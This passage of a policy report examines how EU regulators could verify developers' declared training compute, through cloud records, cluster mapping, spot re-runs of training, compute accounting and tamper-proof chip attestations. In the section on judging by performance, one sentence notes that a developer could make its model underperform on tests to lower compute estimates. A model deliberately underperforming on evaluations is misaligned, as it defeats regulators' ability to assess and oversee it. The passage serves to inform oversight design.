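Electricity data is harder to falsify if it comes from the data centre's operator or power supplier, but the AI Act doesn't guarantee such data. A developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may base the figure on the compute used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Converting that figure back into compute would only reproduce the developer's own estimate, so the AI Office would have to ask how the developer got its energy figure before using it as a check.

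Meter readings cover a building or a group of servers, so they don't separate one training run from other work on the same chips. They are most useful when a developer used the cluster for a single run.

#### Cloud companies' records

Many developers rent their chips, so the cloud company has its own records of how many they used and for how long. Erben and colleagues propose using these records to identify the type of work as well as its size. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks, that suggests a large training run. Data traffic between the chips gives more precise evidence, and cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and monitoring.

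A bill shows how much compute a customer could have used, which sets an upper limit on the size of a run. If the invented developer had rented its 4,096 chips for 90 days and trained for only 57, the bill alone would be consistent with a run of up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and could neither confirm nor refute the declared 8.0 × 10²⁴. Bills are more useful for ruling out large runs by small customers. A company that rented fewer than about 4.7 million H100-hours could not have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in a 16-bit format, even at 60% utilisation, unless it had other chips elsewhere.

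A cloud company's confirmation is also less reliable if the company has a stake in the result. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company can confirm its figures. If a developer rents from several cloud companies, an authority would need records from each of them.

Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle than technology. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States. As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. An honest developer close to the threshold might welcome this, but a dishonest one would not take part.

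### Looking for undeclared runs

#### Identifying large customers

To find unreported training runs, an authority first needs to know who has enough chips to carry them out. It could require cloud companies to identify every customer who rents more than a certain amount of compute, including who owns the customer's business and what the chips are for. Banks already have to make similar checks to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order called for a basic version for foreign customers training very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

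Such a register would give the AI Office a list of companies to compare with the notifications it has received. Being on the list wouldn't prove that a company had trained a model, since it may be running finished models or doing scientific work. The register would also miss companies that own their chips, and it would have the same problem as billing records with foreign data centres.

#### Mapping large clusters

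A map of large computing clusters would cover owners as well as renters. Some of the information is public. Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. An authority could also require cluster owners and chip sellers to report, and it could use satellite images or electricity data to look for undeclared sites. Erben and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring intrusive and suggest using it only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

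The 2023 US order required reporting of clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about 101,000 H100s. A cluster that large could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, far below the reporting limit, could complete the same run in two months. A map of clusters meant for the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would therefore have to include many ordinary clusters, and would show only where an undeclared run could have taken place.

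Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips from the factory is more practical than looking for data centres, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. An authority tracking chips would still have to locate those sold before tracking began, and smuggling would leave gaps.

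#### Judging by performance

An authority can also test a finished model and estimate its compute from the scores, as Epoch AI did for closed models. This requires no confidential data and works for both declared and undeclared models, provided the authority can use the model. Erben and colleagues suggest using it to spot-check models that are supposed to be well below the threshold.

Such estimates are too rough to settle close cases. But if a model declared at 10²³ FLOP performed like models trained with 10²⁵, the AI Office would have good reason to question the figure. The explanation could easily be innocent, since distillation or better algorithms can produce the same result. A developer could also lower the estimate by making its model underperform on the tests.

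#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that the official records are false, which comparing estimates can't detect, or may know about an undeclared run. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of its rules, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for people who work with AI providers. Erben and colleagues would extend whistleblower protection to employees of cloud companies, who could confirm or contradict a developer's account.

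Whistleblowing costs the authority little and can cover almost any kind of breach, but the absence of a report doesn't show that a declared figure is accurate. Few people may see the full compute total, particularly if different teams handle pretraining and post-training. Many of them also work outside the EU, where EU protection against retaliation is difficult to enforce. A whistleblower's report is most useful when it identifies which logs the authority should request.

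### Checks that don't rely on the developer's word

All these methods depend on someone giving the authority truthful information. Researchers have proposed technical checks that would make false records much harder to produce. Most of this work is about treaties between rival states, where each state has to assume that the others will try to cheat. A regulator checking a company faces a less capable opponent, so simpler checks may be enough.

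#### Re-running parts of a training run

Developers regularly save a copy of the model during training so that they can restart after a failure. If they also record the data and settings used between copies, another party can repeat any stretch of the run. It loads one saved copy, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next copy. The match won't always be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently when they do the same work in a different order.

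The verifier can choose a few stretches at random, so it doesn't need to repeat the whole run. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 1,000 recorded stretches of equal size and the verifier repeats 30 of them. If a share f of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

Repeating 30 randomly chosen stretches of the training run would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record if a tenth of the records are false, but only a 26% chance if one in a hundred is. This would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 210,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and cost about $420,000 at $2 per H100-hour.

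Re-running stretches of the training gives strong evidence about the recorded stages, because each stretch has to lead to the next saved copy and the last copy has to match the released model. It doesn't reveal compute that contributed in other ways, such as using a separate model to generate private training data. The EU counts that compute, but the saved copies wouldn't show it.

The arithmetic needs no special chips, but the verifier has to handle the model, its training data and its code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order".

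#### Accounting for all of a data centre's chips

In compute accounting, a data centre records what all its chips did, and a verifier checks those records, partly by re-running some of the work. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run, the data centre can't have hosted an undeclared one. This is one of the few methods that could rule out an undeclared run at a particular site.

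Larger sites need more complete records. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million, or 8% of them, so the operator would have to account for at least 92% of the hours to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99%. Checking each data centre separately isn't enough, because unexplained hours at several sites could add up to a large run.

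The verifier also has to distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption could do this reliably if the operator is trying to hide something. They consider limits on data traffic more promising. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves, but their connection to the outside is fast enough only to send answers to users, not to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Such a limit would probably need only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit the site and keep monitoring it.

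In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before use. They also argued that physical access can often replace missing technology, for instance by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. Hungary has proposed a version of this idea, placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). These teams could look at logs as they are created, but they would see only the work at the host company's offices and clusters.

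#### Chips that sign receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the check into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that can read all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor would record the chip's work and sign its reports with a secret digital key. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the key, so nobody could use it to sign false reports.

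The processors in a large cluster could combine their records into one signed statement, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. A regulator could check the signature without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. Such a statement would be much stronger evidence than a developer's spreadsheet.

The count would still leave out operations on any chips without the device. The raw count would also differ from the legal one, because the EU excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the extra operations from recomputation. Unless the devices could detect these kinds of work, the developer would have to identify them, and the authority would again depend partly on the developer's word.

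In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of this was feasible, but several technical problems remained. Early versions might have to be less secure or use simpler rules. Some parts already existed in confidential computing, a related technology that encrypts data while a chip works on it. However, Nvidia's version did not yet support work spread over several chips, which any large training run requires. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one design could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. Using it everywhere would take much longer because chipmakers, cloud companies and governments would all have to cooperate.

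### Auditing money and auditing FLOP

Auditors have well-tested ways to check spending. Renting chips produces a contract, an invoice and a bank payment, and the cloud company records the same sale in its own books, so an auditor can ask it to confirm the amount. A FLOP total has no comparable paper trail. The developer usually calculates it from other numbers, and nobody else has a reason to keep a matching record.

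That makes a payment easier to verify than a FLOP count, but a "training cost" is often not a payment. For example, an auditor would find no payment of $5.576 million in DeepSeek's accounts, because that figure was calculated from an assumed rental price. If a company owns its chips, an auditor can check that it applied its depreciation method consistently, but another reasonable method would give a different cost.

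Erben and colleagues found that legal thresholds based on cost would be harder to apply than thresholds based on compute, partly because there is no standard rule for which costs to include. They cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, it would cost $14 million, so even the dollar equivalent of the existing threshold is uncertain by a factor of two.

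A financial audit would also not show how efficiently the developer used the chips. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company paid $14 million for 7 million H100-hours. At 20% utilisation, that gives 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60% it gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the payment doesn't show whether the model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Discounts make it even harder to infer compute from spending, especially when the cloud company is also an investor in the developer.

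A FLOP audit would not cover salaries, data purchases or, under the EU's rules, most experiments. It also couldn't show what the developer paid for the computation.
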